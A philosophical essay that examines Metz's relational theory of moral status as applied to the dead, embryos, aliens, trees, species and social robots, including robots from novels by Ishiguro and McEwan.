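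Suppose that a man dies with no relatives or friends, and some medical students use his skull as a football. There is no family to wrong, so the students must be wronging the man himself. But he no longer exists, so it is puzzling how anything could wrong him now. Münch, Müller-Salo and Schwarz (2023), in *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?*, argue that accounts that closely link a corpse's dignity to that of the person who died rely on contestable metaphysical claims. This is a little awkward for Metz, who leaves ancestors out of his theory partly to avoid such claims. Still, someone who doesn't believe in ancestors can think it wrong to break a promise to a friend after her death.

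Metz also suggests two changes to his theory for readers who are sure we have direct duties to the dead. One is to give moral status to anything that recently had the capacity for friendship. He includes "recently" because a body that died many thousands of years ago may now be little more than soil or oil. But an Egyptian mummy is also thousands of years old, and many people think museums should treat it with more respect than soil, so time does not seem to be what matters. Metz adds that even a recent corpse would not have full status, since we should save a living person rather than keep a dead body intact.

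This change would also make it harder to exclude embryos. If a corpse can have some status because the person once had the capacity for friendship, it is unclear why a healthy embryo, which may have that capacity in a few years, should have none. Metz could reply that the dead person had actual friendships, but then he would be relying on actual relationships, and a dead hermit would have no status.

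He also suggests that we can still think of a corpse as part of a "we", even though we cannot help it or support its goals. This might give it a low partial status, below that of a living animal. The suggestion fits many funeral customs. According to *Promoting collaborative care of the human body after cessation of life*, leaders in African churches wash the body in the mortuary, and the grave is a place where the living and the dead keep communicating. But for people who believe this, the relationship is much richer than a feeling of togetherness, and it is with the person who died rather than the body.

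### Unclaimed bodies in medical schools

Some medical schools teach anatomy with the bodies of people whom no relative has come forward to bury. Matisonn and Muade (2022), in *Research on dead human bodies*, argue that under Metz's theory we have no direct duties to such bodies, because the bodies cannot enter into social relationships. They also reach this conclusion from Munamato Chemhuru's religious theory, in which a being's status depends on its purpose within a hierarchy of beings. They take this to support using unclaimed bodies for training and research.

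Matisonn and Muade's reading of Metz's original theory seems right, but their practical conclusion does not follow from it. If a woman who dreaded dissection dies alone, using her body might wrong her even if it does not wrong the body. So Metz's theory supports their conclusion only if indirect duties do not rule out using the bodies.

The anatomist David Gareth Jones makes a related objection in *The rise of informed consent and retreat from dependence upon unclaimed bodies* (2025). He argues that denying status to the dead ignores the moral status of their families and communities. He adds that some scholars regard corpses as "quasi persons", that many indigenous groups have firm beliefs about caring for the dead, and that using unclaimed bodies in South Africa continues a history of racial science. He allows that using a body may not be wrong if a thorough search has found nobody with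 an interest in it.

Shupe (2025) is stricter, arguing that whole-body donation requires either the dead person's prior consent or the explicit permission of the next of kin. This rule would protect the woman who died alone, while Jones's exception might not protect her unless we also count the wishes she had while alive.

### A "we" without welfare

Embryos and corpses have no welfare, but people can regard either as one of their own. In 2018 Metz allowed that people might feel a sense of "we" with an embryo, but said that any moral status this gave it would be much lower than a late foetus's. He later suggested that the same feeling might give a corpse some status, and referred readers to the discussion of embryos in his 2022 book, *A Relational Moral Theory*.

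A baby with anencephaly, who will never be conscious, is perhaps the best case for the idea that a sense of "we" is enough for partial moral status. Her parents may name her, dress her and hold her until she dies, and people don't usually find it strange that they think of her as part of the family. If the idea is right, her parents' sense of "we" gives her partial moral status.

It is hard to say what we would then owe her for her own sake. We can handle her gently and give her a funeral, but neither will benefit her. Both matter greatly to her parents, which seems reason enough to do them.

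People can also feel a sense of "we" with things that plainly have no moral status. A family may feel bound up with the house where four generations grew up, and grieve when a developer knocks it down. The developer may have wronged the family, but not the house. Metz could exclude the house by requiring that the thing be human, but he rejects appeals to species. If he instead requires that it have a welfare, the embryo, the corpse and the baby with anencephaly all lose whatever status the feeling gave them.

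It seems better to explain our duties by their connection to someone whose life does go better or worse, even if at another time. We treat a dead friend's body with respect because of the person she was. A woman in the first weeks of pregnancy avoids alcohol for the sake of the child she expects to have, although the embryo has no welfare yet. A frozen embryo that nobody will implant has never been such a person and will never become one. If destroying it wrongs anyone, it probably wrongs the couple who hoped it would become their child.

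## Intelligent aliens with whom we cannot interact

Intelligent aliens might have rich lives and close friendships with one another, yet be unable to have any relationship with us. This would reverse the case of an embryo or a corpse, which people can think of as one of their own although it has no life that can go better or worse. Molefe uses such aliens to ask why, on Metz's account, the friendship that matters has to be friendship with human beings.

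Molefe imagines Martians with a capacity he calls "friendship2", which is exactly like the human capacity, "friendship1", except that Martians have it. They share a way of life and care about one another's welfare, as we do. But for some strange biological reason, which Molefe does not specify, humans and Martians cannot interact at all. If moral status depends on being able to relate to human beings, these Martians have none. Molefe finds this arbitrary because, if the capacity for friendship is valuable enough to ground moral status, it should not matter that the friends are Martians.

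In 2012 Metz conceded that his account makes an "irreducible appeal to humanity". He usually answers the charge of anthropocentrism by saying that animals matter for their own sake too. This does not meet Molefe's complaint, because Metz could give many other beings some status and still use human beings as the standard for measuring it.

The strength of the objection depends on what "cannot interact" means. It could mean that we cannot affect the Martians at all, or that we can help and harm them but not befriend them. Molefe also describes a world in which humans have died out and only Martians and animals remain.

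### Aliens we cannot affect

In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz replies that if nothing we did could affect the Martians' goals or quality of life, we would owe them nothing. He says the same about a species of intelligent, sentient beings in another galaxy. They would still have final value, and perhaps even dignity, but no moral status in relation to us.

This seems right about duties, since nobody can have a duty to feed someone she cannot reach. It is less clear that the beings in the other galaxy lack moral status. Metz disregards obstacles that could disappear without any change in a being's nature, and distance seems to be one of them. Suppose an astronaut's ship drifts so far from Earth that nobody can ever reach her or send her a message. She surely keeps her moral status, because she is as capable of friendship as she was before launch. Suppose also that an alien just as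 capable of friendship lives on the planet nearest to her. We cannot reach either of them, and it would be odd to say that only the astronaut has moral status.

Metz could solve this problem by separating a being's status from the duties people have towards it at a given time. The astronaut and the alien would both have moral status, because people could befriend them if they were nearby. But nobody would currently owe them anything, because nobody could do anything for them. This solution seems to fit his theory better than his own reply does.

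His suggestion that the distant aliens might have dignity also creates a difficulty. He normally bases dignity on the capacity for friendly relationships. If these aliens have dignity for that reason, it must be because they can befriend one another, not because of any relationship with human beings.

In Molefe's example, the barrier is the Martians' biology rather than distance. But a difference in biology seems much more likely to prevent friendship than to prevent harm. It is hard to think of a biological barrier that would block every effect we could have on them. If Martians have bodies, a falling rocket could crush them, and if they breathe, we could poison their air.

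### Aliens we can help but not befriend

Suppose that humans and Martians make each other violently ill at close range, and neither can understand the other's words or gestures. But a human engineer can see that air is leaking from a Martian dome and can seal the crack by remote control. Metz's reply about beings we cannot affect does not apply here, because the engineer can save everyone in the dome.

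In 2012 Metz briefly discussed an alien that could be friends with its own kind but not with us. He said a full answer would depend on which aspects of friendship were impossible and why. But he thought that, if forced to choose, he would have more reason to rescue an alien from a species that could befriend us than one from a species that could not. He suggested that the best explanation might be that the first alien has a higher moral status.

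Another explanation is that the rescue could lead to a friendship, which would be good for both sides. To remove that possibility, suppose that each alien would fly home immediately and never meet a human again. Both have families waiting for them and the same number of years left to live. In this case it seems right to flip a coin to choose between them, so the prospect of friendship probably explains much of Metz's intuition.

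The question for Metz's account is whether our ability to help the Martians in the dome is enough to give them moral status. The engineer can show them a good deal of solidarity. She knows they will suffocate, and she can want to save them for their own sake. Her sympathy may be weaker than it would be for a dog, because she cannot tell what a frightened Martian feels. She can also partly identify with them by supporting their goal of staying alive, but she cannot enjoy a sense of togetherness with them.

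That would matter if the question were whether she and the Martians could be friends, since solidarity without identity is closer to philanthropy. It seems to matter much less for partial moral status. In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz says that a being has at least partial status, roughly, if it has intentional states and a quality of life and we can affect it. The Martians meet this test, so the engineer would wrong them if she could save them by pressing a button and didn't bother.

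It is harder to say how much moral status these aliens have. Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights* holds that if we meet an intelligent alien, "even a tasty one", we should not think only of eating it. Metz can agree, because the pleasure of a meal is a trivial interest. But suppose a stranded crew will starve unless they kill either a Martian or the ship's dog. If being a subject of friendship means being able to befriend human beings, Martians can only be objects of friendship, and people can befriend a dog much more fully. The Martian would then have a lower status than the dog, so the crew should kill the Martian, even though Martians write poems for one another and sit up at night with their sick children.

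Metz would presumably reject this conclusion. But he ranks extreme psychopaths above animals because people can befriend psychopaths more fully, and that reason does not apply to these Martians.

It would be better to count any being that can befriend someone, human or not, as a subject of friendship. Metz's definition of a subject allows this, because it mentions only identifying with "others" and acting for their sake. The Martians would then be subjects as well as objects, which would give them full moral status. But Metz would have to give up his suggestion that aliens who can befriend us rank above aliens who can befriend only one another.

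This would also fit better with how philosophers usually talk about Martians. As Metz himself noted in 2017, critics of speciesism often argue that intelligent, sentient Martians would have moral status. Their argument relies on what the Martians' minds are like, and it would be just as appealing if Martians and humans could never be friends.

### The last human being

Molefe also thinks Metz's account is defeated by the "last man" objection, which the philosopher Richard Routley made famous in 1973. Suppose the last person on Earth is about to die and can arrange for the planet to blow up after her death. No human being will ever be worse off as a result. If it would still be horrendous for her to do this, nature probably matters for its own sake. Molefe argues that Metz cannot say so, because Metz makes the value of everything else depend on human beings.

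In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz replies that natural things could keep their final value after human beings had died out. He also points out that the last person is still a human agent with duties. She can see that many animals have intentions and lives that can go well or badly, and she would wrong them by destroying the planet. This is true even though the explosion comes after her death, just as someone who buries a landmine and then dies still wrongs the child who later steps on it.

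This is a good answer for animals. It does not cover a forest without animals, because Metz can say only that the last person would destroy something valuable, not that she would wrong the trees.

It is also unclear whether the animals would keep their moral status if she leaves them alone and dies. Metz writes that parts of nature would have no moral status from humanity's perspective if no human agents existed. Molefe reads the account more generously, observing in a footnote that animals would keep their status without us because it depends on their being able to relate to human beings, not on their actually doing so. His reading seems more faithful to the basic idea, because a goat's nature does not change when the last human being dies, just as the astronaut's does not change when her ship drifts out of range.

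### What Martians would owe to goats

Molefe doubts that goats would benefit much even if they kept their status. He imagines Martians taking over the Earth after human beings have gone. The Martians can make the goats' lives better or worse, so they should have duties to the goats. But Metz's account refers only to relationships with human beings, and Martians cannot have those. So Molefe thinks the account doesn't explain the wrongs Martians might do to animals.

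Metz accepts this point in his chapter for Tosam and Masitera. He agrees that Martians could have direct duties to one another and to goats, turtles and pigeons. But he limits his account to what human agents owe, partly because he thinks philosophers have more urgent things to work out than the duties of hypothetical aliens. As far as we know, we are not in contact with any other moral agents.

His other reason concerns the meaning of moral words. According to the causal theory of reference, the word "water" referred to H2O even before anyone had heard of hydrogen or oxygen, because H2O was what people were drinking and washing in when they used the word. Metz thinks many moral words work in a similar way. Humans applied words like "wrong" to certain behaviour, and the nature of that behaviour partly determines what the words mean. Beings with different bodies, societies and surroundings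 might have applied their moral words to different behaviour. Metz concludes that unless we know how they use those words, we have to leave open what has moral status from their standpoint.

He compares this with Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published in 1991. On this imaginary planet, people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their choices, as we do, but they apply the words to different actions. Roughly, we might apply "right" to the actions with the best consequences, while they apply it to actions that obey certain rules.

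Horgan and Timmons meant this as an objection to the causal theory. Suppose we call it right to break a promise in order to save more lives, and the aliens call it wrong. If the causal theory is true, the two sides are talking past each other, like an American and a Briton who use "football" for different games. But we and the aliens seem to disagree about whether to break the promise. Metz therefore relies on a consequence of the causal theory that Horgan and Timmons regard as a reason to reject it.

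The consequence is also awkward in the goat case. Suppose a Martian sets fire to a goat for fun. If our word "wrong" applies only to human actions, we cannot call the Martian's act wrong. But the goat's pain is just as bad whoever lights the fire, and it seems to give Martians the same reason to stop as it gives us.

The position would be even more uncomfortable if the Martians arrived while we were still here and began to farm us. We would want to tell them that they were wronging us. But their moral words might concern what Martians can befriend, and they might find us as hard to befriend as we find trout. They could then sincerely reply that we have low moral status. If each kind of agent has its own moral status relation, neither side has to be mistaken.

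Metz could say more about Molefe's Martians, since we know that their capacity for friendship is exactly like ours. He could propose that a being's status for any kind of agent depends on the extent to which characteristic agents of that kind can befriend it. This would explain why Martians should not burn goats. But each kind of agent would have its own ranking of beings. Goats might rank far above pigeons for us and far below them for Martians with feathers, and there would be no further fact about which animal really had the higher status.

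Jecker and Atuire's relational theory, Emergent Personhood, has a similar restriction. The theory, which they summarise in *Authors meet critics* (2025), combines the African idea that personhood rests on social relations with the Western idea that all human beings are moral equals. They want it to be compelling for human beings and do not claim a "view from nowhere". They hold that extraterrestrial creatures, and even their planets, could acquire personhood in much the same way as non-human beings and lands on Earth. If this requires a relationship with us, aliens we have never met are not yet persons, however friendly they are. Metz's account has the advantage here because it can give moral status to any aliens we could befriend, even before we meet them.

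### Counting friendship with anyone

In 2012 Metz considered and rejected the obvious amendment to his account, which is to count friendship with any being capable of it. This change would give the Martians full status, because they can befriend one another, and would remove the special role of human beings. It would also give a goat the same status for every agent, so a Martian who burned a goat would wrong it just as we would.

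But the amendment creates a problem in the case of beings that can only receive friendship, because how easy they are to befriend depends on who is trying. If only beings that actually exist count, a goldfish might owe its moral status to a species in a distant galaxy that adores goldfish. If merely possible beings count too, we can imagine a perfect friend for any animal that has aims and welfare. Goldfish, dogs and Rosa would then all have the same status, and Metz would lose his reply to the argument from marginal cases.

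A more limited amendment would count a being's ability to befriend anyone, but still measure its ability to receive friendship by what human beings can do. The table compares how the options apply to the Martians we can help, assuming that Metz's own account requires subjects to be able to befriend human beings.

| | Only friendship with humans counts | Giving friendship to anyone counts | Giving it to anyone and receiving it from any possible being count |
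|---|---|---|---|
| Martians | Partial, perhaps below dogs | Full | Full |
| Rosa | Partial, above dogs | Partial, above dogs | Partial, equal to dogs |
| Goldfish | Partial, below dogs | Partial, below dogs | Partial, equal to dogs |
| Martians' duties to goats | Left open | Left open | The same as ours |

The limited amendment seems the best of these for Metz, and he may already be close to accepting it. Metz relied on work by Frans de Waal to rank apes, and much of that work is about how apes treat other apes. If a chimpanzee's sympathy for other chimpanzees can raise its status, a Martian's sympathy for other Martians should be able to do the same.

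Metz would still need to explain why the moral status of beings that can only receive friendship should depend on human capacities. His restriction to human agents explains part of this, because what we owe a being depends on whether we can help or harm it. But we can help some beings without being able to feel close to them, and it is not clear why our inability to feel close to them should mean we owe them less.

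## Trees, species and ecosystems

People can help a redwood by putting out fires or keeping walkers off its roots, and some people care about redwoods for the trees' own sake. But as far as anyone knows, a redwood has no feelings or desires. On a theory like Metz's, its moral status depends on whether people can show solidarity with such a thing.

Metz thinks that trees, species and ecosystems cannot receive friendship. This is why he says that the last human being would wrong the animals by blowing up the planet, but does not say the same of the trees. Ashley Coates, a philosopher in Johannesburg, thinks that Metz's own account of friendly relationships leads to a different conclusion.

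### Why Metz requires welfare

A redwood can do well or badly as a specimen of its kind. Being a good specimen, tall and free of disease, is a perfectionist good. On most accounts, welfare depends instead on pleasure and pain, or on getting what one wants.

Metz cannot ignore perfectionist goods, since on his account solidarity includes helping people to become better as well as happier. He therefore holds that we can show solidarity with a being by promoting its perfectionist good, but only if it also has welfare. He follows Martha Nussbaum, who thinks that flourishing as a member of one's kind can matter as much for moral status as living a good life, though only in beings that have welfare.

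In 2012 he said that this is the easiest way to exclude knives, and his 2022 book adds cancers to the things excluded. A knife is a good knife if it is sharp, and a cancer is presumably a good cancer if it spreads. If promoting this sort of good were enough for solidarity, someone who sharpened a knife for the knife's own sake would be showing it solidarity, and the knife might then have moral status.

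The condition excludes redwoods and knives. It also excludes species and ecosystems, which in Metz's view have neither goals nor lives that could go better or worse.

Metz allows that redwoods and ecosystems could still have final value, as he thinks some pieces of music do, and that protecting them may justify some loss to people and animals. Townspeople might build a road around a redwood and accept longer journeys without thinking they owed this to the tree.

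### Guilt, shame and a felled redwood

Metz supports his view by predicting how a woman who is "not yet in the grip of a theory" would feel after destroying a redwood. Any guilt would be about the animals and people she has affected, including future generations, while she would be more likely to feel shame about the tree itself. He thinks guilt is much better evidence of moral status, because people are also ashamed of being poor, looking unattractive or having been wronged, none of which involves doing anything wrong.

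These examples show that shame can occur without wrongdoing. But the argument also assumes that people who wrong something usually feel guilty towards it, which is doubtful. Metz thinks it is seriously wrong to eat factory-farmed chicken for the taste, yet many people do so and feel no guilt towards the chickens. If the absence of guilt does not count against the chickens' moral status, it is unclear why it should count against the redwood's.

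Metz could limit the test to people who know the facts. Someone who had seen how the chickens lived might well feel guilty, but a botanist who had studied the redwood for twenty years might also feel guilty towards the tree. Upbringing probably matters as well. A person raised to see trees as relatives is no more influenced by a theory than someone raised to see them as timber, so it isn't obvious whose feelings the test should use. Metz claims only that the test gives some initial reason to exclude trees. Even that claim may be too strong, because how guilty people feel depends partly on whether they already believe that a tree can be wronged.

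### Whether the requirement is necessary

In a 2025 article in *Environmental Ethics*, Coates argues that Metz's theory gives some moral status to trees and even to inanimate parts of nature. He begins with the welfare requirement, which, as Metz states it, looks like an extra clause added to get the right result about knives. The idea of being concerned for another's good doesn't explain why only beings with welfare should qualify.

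Metz could defend the requirement in a more principled way, by arguing that a correct account of friendly relationships has to exclude knives and cancers, which obviously can't be objects of one. Coates agrees, but he thinks the account already excludes them without the requirement. A collector may care about a knife for its own sake, watch it for rust and keep the blade sharp, which would count as solidarity if perfectionist goods were enough. But a friendly relationship also needs identity, and the collector does not think of himself and the knife as a "we". Coates doubts that people can show even solidarity with a cancer.

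This defence depends on generalisations about human psychology that could be false. Some people treat artefacts as companions. A family that feels bound up with its old house may also want the house to stay in good repair for the house's own sake, even after selling it and moving abroad. That looks like both identity and solidarity, so without the welfare requirement the house might have moral status. The defence may not exclude every cancer either. One cancer of dogs has survived for thousands of years by passing from dog to dog like a parasite, and a biologist who spent her career studying it might come to hope that it never completely dies out.

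Even if the generalisations are true, they seem to give the wrong explanation. If people started to feel a bond with their kitchen knives, we would not conclude that leaving a knife out in the rain wronged it. The reason nobody can wrong a knife is surely that nothing is good or bad for the knife itself, not that we feel distant from it. The welfare requirement captures this, so Metz may have a better reason for it than the one he gives.

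He may also think that the requirement follows from what friendliness is. Coates notes that, according to Metz's book, a tree cannot share a life with others or care for their quality of life, nor can others share a life with a tree or care for its quality of life. If friendliness means caring about another's quality of life, then befriending a tree is impossible by definition. Coates replies that "friendly" is only an approximate English label for a relationship that Metz found in African ethics. It makes sense to speak of loving a forest or living in harmony with it, even if it may sound confused to speak of befriending one.

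The reply works against an argument that rests on the English word. But Coates accepts that Metz could rebuild his theory around friendship in the narrower sense. That would move the theory further from the African sources, and Samuel and Fayemi already complain that the appeal to capacities is foreign to African thought. Someone who cares mainly about whether the theory is true may find this distance easy to accept.

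### Reports of kinship with nature

If Metz drops the welfare requirement, a tree could in principle be an object of the relationship. Coates still has to show that characteristic human beings can relate to trees in this way. He appeals to reports by people who seem to do so, and to explanations of how they come to.

Many of the reports come from African environmental ethics. According to a survey by Kevin Behrens, which Coates draws on, many African writers believe that natural things depend on one another and that people should therefore live in harmony with the whole community of nature. These writers often describe the relationship in family terms, as one of care and mutual support. Behrens himself includes everything in the "web of life", even organisms without feelings and the inanimate things that help sustain them. Kelbessa (2015), in *African Environmental Ethics, Indigenous Knowledge,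 and Environmental Challenges*, likewise holds that a thing need not be rational or intelligent to be an object of moral concern, and that human beings have an obligation towards nature because of its unity.

The biocentrist Paul Taylor describes two ways of coming to feel a connection with other living things. One is to think of ourselves as one species among many, subject to the same laws of genetics and natural selection as an oak. The other starts with one organism. A naturalist who watches an orchid for several years may begin to mind when it has a bad summer, and may learn to look at the world from its point of view. Taylor thinks that even an organism without consciousness has a point of view in this sense, because all its activities are directed towards its own preservation. He calls such an organism a "teleological centre of life".

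J. Baird Callicott, who developed Leopold's land ethic, bases it on a theory of moral sentiments like those of David Hume and Adam Smith. As Coates presents his view, humans evolved to respond with sympathy to members of their own social group. We learn from the theory of evolution that other creatures are our kin, and from ecology that we belong to one community with plants, animals, soils and waters. Callicott expects any psychologically normal person who understands this to automatically extend sympathy to the whole community.

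Coates concludes that non-sentient organisms and inanimate members of the web of life have moral status, but less than sentient animals do. People can relate to a river only as part of the web. They can also relate to a redwood as a product of evolution and as an organism with goals of its own, so he thinks they can relate to it more fully. A dog shares all these features and also has feelings.

| | With the welfare requirement | Without it, according to Coates |
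|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Full | Full |
| Dog | Partial | Partial |
| Redwood | None | Partial, below sentient animals |
| River | None | Partial, below living things |
| Knife | None | None |

This ranking is attractive because it gives biocentrists and holists part of what they want without their least plausible conclusions. Trees matter, but not as much as human beings, and individuals matter apart from their ecosystems. Coates admits that the ranking will not appeal to everyone. Metz defends his theory largely on the grounds that it fits our intuitions, so if readers find it implausible that trees have moral status, Coates's argument gives them a reason to doubt the theory.

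### Whether the kinship is a projection

People sometimes project feelings onto trees, as a child does onto a table when saying sorry for bumping into it. They may pity a tree, for instance, because they imagine that the saw hurts. Metz compares beings on the basis of full information, so he can disregard sympathy that depends on a false belief. But Taylor and Callicott appeal to the true beliefs that we share ancestors with trees and would starve without plants, so a sense of "we" with a forest need not be a projection.

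The African reports are harder to interpret. *Relational Anthropocentrism* argues that the African worldview revolves around human interests, although it also recognises that people and the rest of nature depend on one another. If so, an elder who tells people to live in harmony with a forest may partly be telling them what they owe to other people. Religious beliefs also complicate the evidence, because someone who believes that a divine energy runs through a river does not relate to it as a lifeless thing. Since Metz leaves such beliefs out of his theory, he could reasonably decline to count relationships that depend on them.

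Solidarity is a greater difficulty than identity, at least for inanimate things. Showing solidarity with a river means promoting the river's own good, and it is not clear that a river has one. Clean water is good for the trout in the river and the people who drink from it. But a lake that is naturally too acidic for fish is not a worse lake for that reason. Caring about a river seems to mean caring about those who live in it or use it. If so, our duties concerning the river are indirect.

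Ecosystems raise a similar problem. Some lakes slowly fill with silt and become marshes, then woods. Ecologists regard this as an ordinary process, and it is hard to say whether a friend of the lake should dredge it.

Coates's treatment of inanimate things also fits badly with the rest of Metz's theory. A boulder in a stream belongs to the web of life if trout shelter behind it, while an identical boulder on the Moon does not. But moving a boulder to the Moon would not change its nature, so on Metz's theory both boulders should have the same status. Coates could give both some status, but he would then need a reason other than the web of life.

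If Callicott is right that ethics ultimately rests on human sentiments, perhaps sympathy for soil needs no more justification than sympathy for a dog. But then a family's feelings for its old house would seem to need no more justification either. We need some way to judge whether a feeling suits its object, and an obvious candidate is whether the object has a welfare.

### Whether anyone can wrong a tree

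The case for trees is better than the case for rivers. Drought is bad for a redwood regardless of what anyone wants, whereas bluntness is bad in a knife only because people want knives to cut. Coates could use this difference to exclude knives and houses without relying on psychology. It would not exclude the bacteria that cause cholera, which evolved just as redwoods did and also act in ways that preserve themselves. His category of non-sentient organisms seems to include these bacteria, although people can hardly feel more solidarity with them than with cancer.

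Even if an act is bad for a tree, it may not wrong the tree. Suppose a gardener pulls up a healthy seedling and plants an equally healthy one in its place. It is hard to see what complaint anyone could make on the first seedling's behalf. If he painlessly killed a healthy puppy and bought another just like it, most of us would think he had wronged the first puppy. An ancient redwood differs from a seedling because nobody could replace it within a lifetime. But nobody could replace a medieval cathedral either, and we can explain why destroying one would be terrible without supposing that we owe the cathedral anything.

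Metz's rules for conflicts create a further problem for Coates's extension. One of them forbids sacrificing the urgent interests of a being with partial status for a person's trivial interests. If redwoods have partial status and an urgent interest in staying alive, the same is presumably true of tulips, and it would be wrong to cut them for a vase. Coates could say that a plant's interest in staying alive is never urgent, or that the rule applies only above a certain level of status. Either answer would let us pick flowers but would leave redwoods with much less protection than the term "moral status" suggests.

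The order of the ranking is also somewhat doubtful. Coates places sentient organisms above non-sentient ones because sentience gives people another way to relate to them, so if slugs can feel, they rank above the old oak on a village green. But villagers may feel much closer to the oak than to the slugs beneath it, and may have a better idea of how to help it. A theory based on how fully people can relate to each might well rank the slugs below the oak.

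### Species

A species is a group distinct from its members, so it could matter in its own right whether or not its members do. Samuel and Fayemi object that Metz's theory cannot account for the standing of species populations, and think this has severe implications for conservation in Africa and elsewhere.

In his chapter for Tosam and Masitera, Metz quotes part of their argument. They find it implausible to give every individual animal moral standing, as we do with human beings, because people eat animals, use their skins and depend on them to flourish. Metz answers that these are reasons to protect species for the benefit of people, so they support only indirect duties. This is a fair answer to the passage he quotes. A better argument for populations may be that conservationists sometimes kill a few animals so that a herd can survive. But if only the herd had moral status, it would also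 be permissible to torture those few.

The two sides agree about many actual cases. Samuel and Fayemi want to protect beluga whales if human actions threaten them. Metz does too, both for the sake of each whale and for the sake of the people and other animals that depend on biodiversity.

To show that nothing more is needed, Metz returns to guilt. He thinks that someone who wiped out a species of beetle for a trivial benefit would feel guilty about the individual beetles and about the effects on other animals and people, but not so clearly about the species as well. A species of frog would have been a better example, because Metz doubts that insects have moral status. If they have none, guilt towards individual beetles is misplaced, and his test would support moral status for beings that his own theory excludes.

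Behrens writes in *An African account of the moral obligation to preserve biodiversity* that species are disappearing at up to 100 times the natural rate, and that philosophers have struggled to explain what we owe to a species beyond what we owe to its members. He thinks African ideas can help. The difficulty is clearest when no member suffers. Suppose the last twenty frogs of some species live in a zoo and will breed only if they hear a recording of rain, which their keeper is too lazy to play. Each frog lives a long and comfortable life, no other animal depends on the species, and it dies out. The keeper does not seem to have wronged any of the frogs, yet something bad has happened.

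It is less clear that it was bad for the species. A species can also end by gradually evolving into another one, and nobody thinks that is bad for the earlier species. In the zoo case, we probably regret that the world has lost a kind of frog that took millions of years to evolve. Metz can explain this regret, but not by appealing only to duties to individual animals and people, as he does with the beetles. He also has to say that the species had final value, which he is already willing to say about redwoods.

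## Social robots and AI systems

A companion chatbot can ask how your interview went, remember your sister's name and comfort you when you are sad, yet perhaps nothing is good or bad for the chatbot itself. A redwood is the opposite case, since it can be healthy or diseased but cannot do what friends do. People who act like friends also have lives that can go well or badly, so we rarely need to ask whether their moral status comes from how they act or from having such lives. We do need to ask this about machines, because they may act like friends without having lives that can go well or badly.

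### Klara and Adam

In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) argue that a robot can be a person because of its place in a human community, whether or not it feels anything. By "person" they mean a being with high moral status, which often includes a right to life. They draw on the African idea of ubuntu, which roughly means "humanness", and apply it to robots from two novels.

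Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a solar-powered "artificial friend" to Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother hopes that if Josie died, Klara could replace her. Klara comes to think this would have failed, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her, not inside Josie herself. The article applies the same thought to Klara, arguing that her relationships and kindness make her a person, rather than her technology. She is loyal to Josie and grows close to Josie's mother and boyfriend, whereas customers never take to a newer generation of technically superior robots.

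The robot Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is sentient and much cleverer than his owners, Charlie and Miranda. He discovers that Miranda once lied in court to convict a man who had raped her best friend. Adam reports the lie, and Miranda goes to prison. He also gives away the money he has earned for the couple, who hope to adopt a boy called Mark, and Charlie kills Adam with a hammer.

On the ubuntu view, a being is a person if and only if it communes with others and has pro-social virtues such as loyalty and compassion. Jecker and colleagues think Adam neither communes with others nor has these virtues. A utilitarian would count him as a person because he can suffer, and a Kantian because he can reason about morality, but it is less clear that either would count Klara. Jecker and colleagues still do not regard Adam as a mere object, like a robot vacuum cleaner. They think people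 may reprogramme or even destroy a dangerous robot, but that Charlie was wrong to destroy Adam so violently.

Metz bases moral status on what a being is able to do, whereas on this view it also depends on how well the being does it. The difference matters for Adam, who in the novel falls in love with Miranda, writes her haiku and gives money to charity. He seems able to care about others, even if he treats his own household terribly. If so, Metz's account would probably give him full moral status, since choosing not to sympathise with someone does not lower one's status. That verdict seems better, because a man who reports his sister for perjury and gives away the family's savings may be a bad brother, but he has as much right to life as anyone else.

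Klara ends the novel in a scrapyard, after Josie has grown up and left home. If being a person requires a current place in a community, Klara is losing her status just when she most needs it. A possible reply is that she developed her capacity for relationships and used it well, and nothing that happens later can change that. But the paper also compares robots to ancestors, and in the tradition it describes, duties to ancestors fade as the ancestors' connection with the community fades.

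### Whether Klara has to feel anything

One objection is that Klara may behave compassionately without feeling compassion. Jecker and colleagues reply that we don't properly understand even human consciousness, so we shouldn't use consciousness to assess machines. They also point out that many theories, such as Leopold's and Taylor's, do not require sentience for moral status. Jecker and colleagues think sentience may add to a robot's personhood but is not essential to it. They cite a proposal by Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley that what matters in a robotic carer is how it expresses care, not what it feels.

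Our ignorance about consciousness seems to be a reason for caution rather than for thinking consciousness irrelevant. Being unsure whether crabs feel pain, for example, makes it more important to find out. The comparison with Taylor is also imperfect, because an orchid has a good of its own that drought can damage. To treat Klara in the same way, we would have to say what is good for her. Her need for sunlight to keep working is not enough to show that she has a good of her own, since a torch needs batteries in the same way.

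The novel may also mislead us, because Klara narrates it. Readers follow her hopes and worries from the inside, so they naturally take her to be conscious. To test whether relationships are enough for moral status, we should instead imagine a robot that does everything Klara does but that we know feels nothing. If Josie's family threw this robot away without a thought, that would be sad and might show something bad about them, but it is much less obvious that they would wrong the robot.

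### Saving a robot or a human being

Suppose someone can save either Klara, a robot, or Josie, a human, but not both. Jecker and colleagues think that both human and robot rescuers should save Josie, other things being equal. They say the same about Klara-Q+, an imaginary robot that relates to people better than any human being can. They consider ranking her below, level with or above human beings, and they rank her below because we judge from a human standpoint.

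They find a similar preference among American soldiers in Iraq, who gave medals to damaged bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them, yet still sent robots instead of people to do the most dangerous work. This fits the view that robots matter, but less than we do. The soldiers' behavior would be equally consistent with fondness for machines that had no moral status, as sailors are often fond of their ships.

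Klara-Q+, a robot that relates to people better than anyone else does, is awkward for the theory. Under the theory, a being of any type can be a person, and there is no strict hierarchy between humans and non-humans. If moral status depends on relating well to people, Klara-Q+ should rank at least as high as we do. Our human standpoint explains why we use relationships with human beings as the measure, but not why a robot with the highest score should rank below humans.

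The paper allows one kind of exception. In a choice between Klara and an unreformable Adolf Hitler, it favors saving Klara because Hitler destroyed human communities.

### Gordon's objections

In *The African Relational Account of Social Robots*, Gordon (2022) is inclined to think that robots like those in the novels would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future. He objects to the relational reasons for granting it. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) quote and answer his main objections in *Two Steps Forward*.

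Gordon first questions the claim that intelligence matters morally only when it serves social life. He says a machine's intelligence is general, because the machine applies it to everything it does. The authors accept this description but don't see how it undermines their view. That seems right, since a doctor's intelligence is also general, and we can still admire her for using it to help patients.

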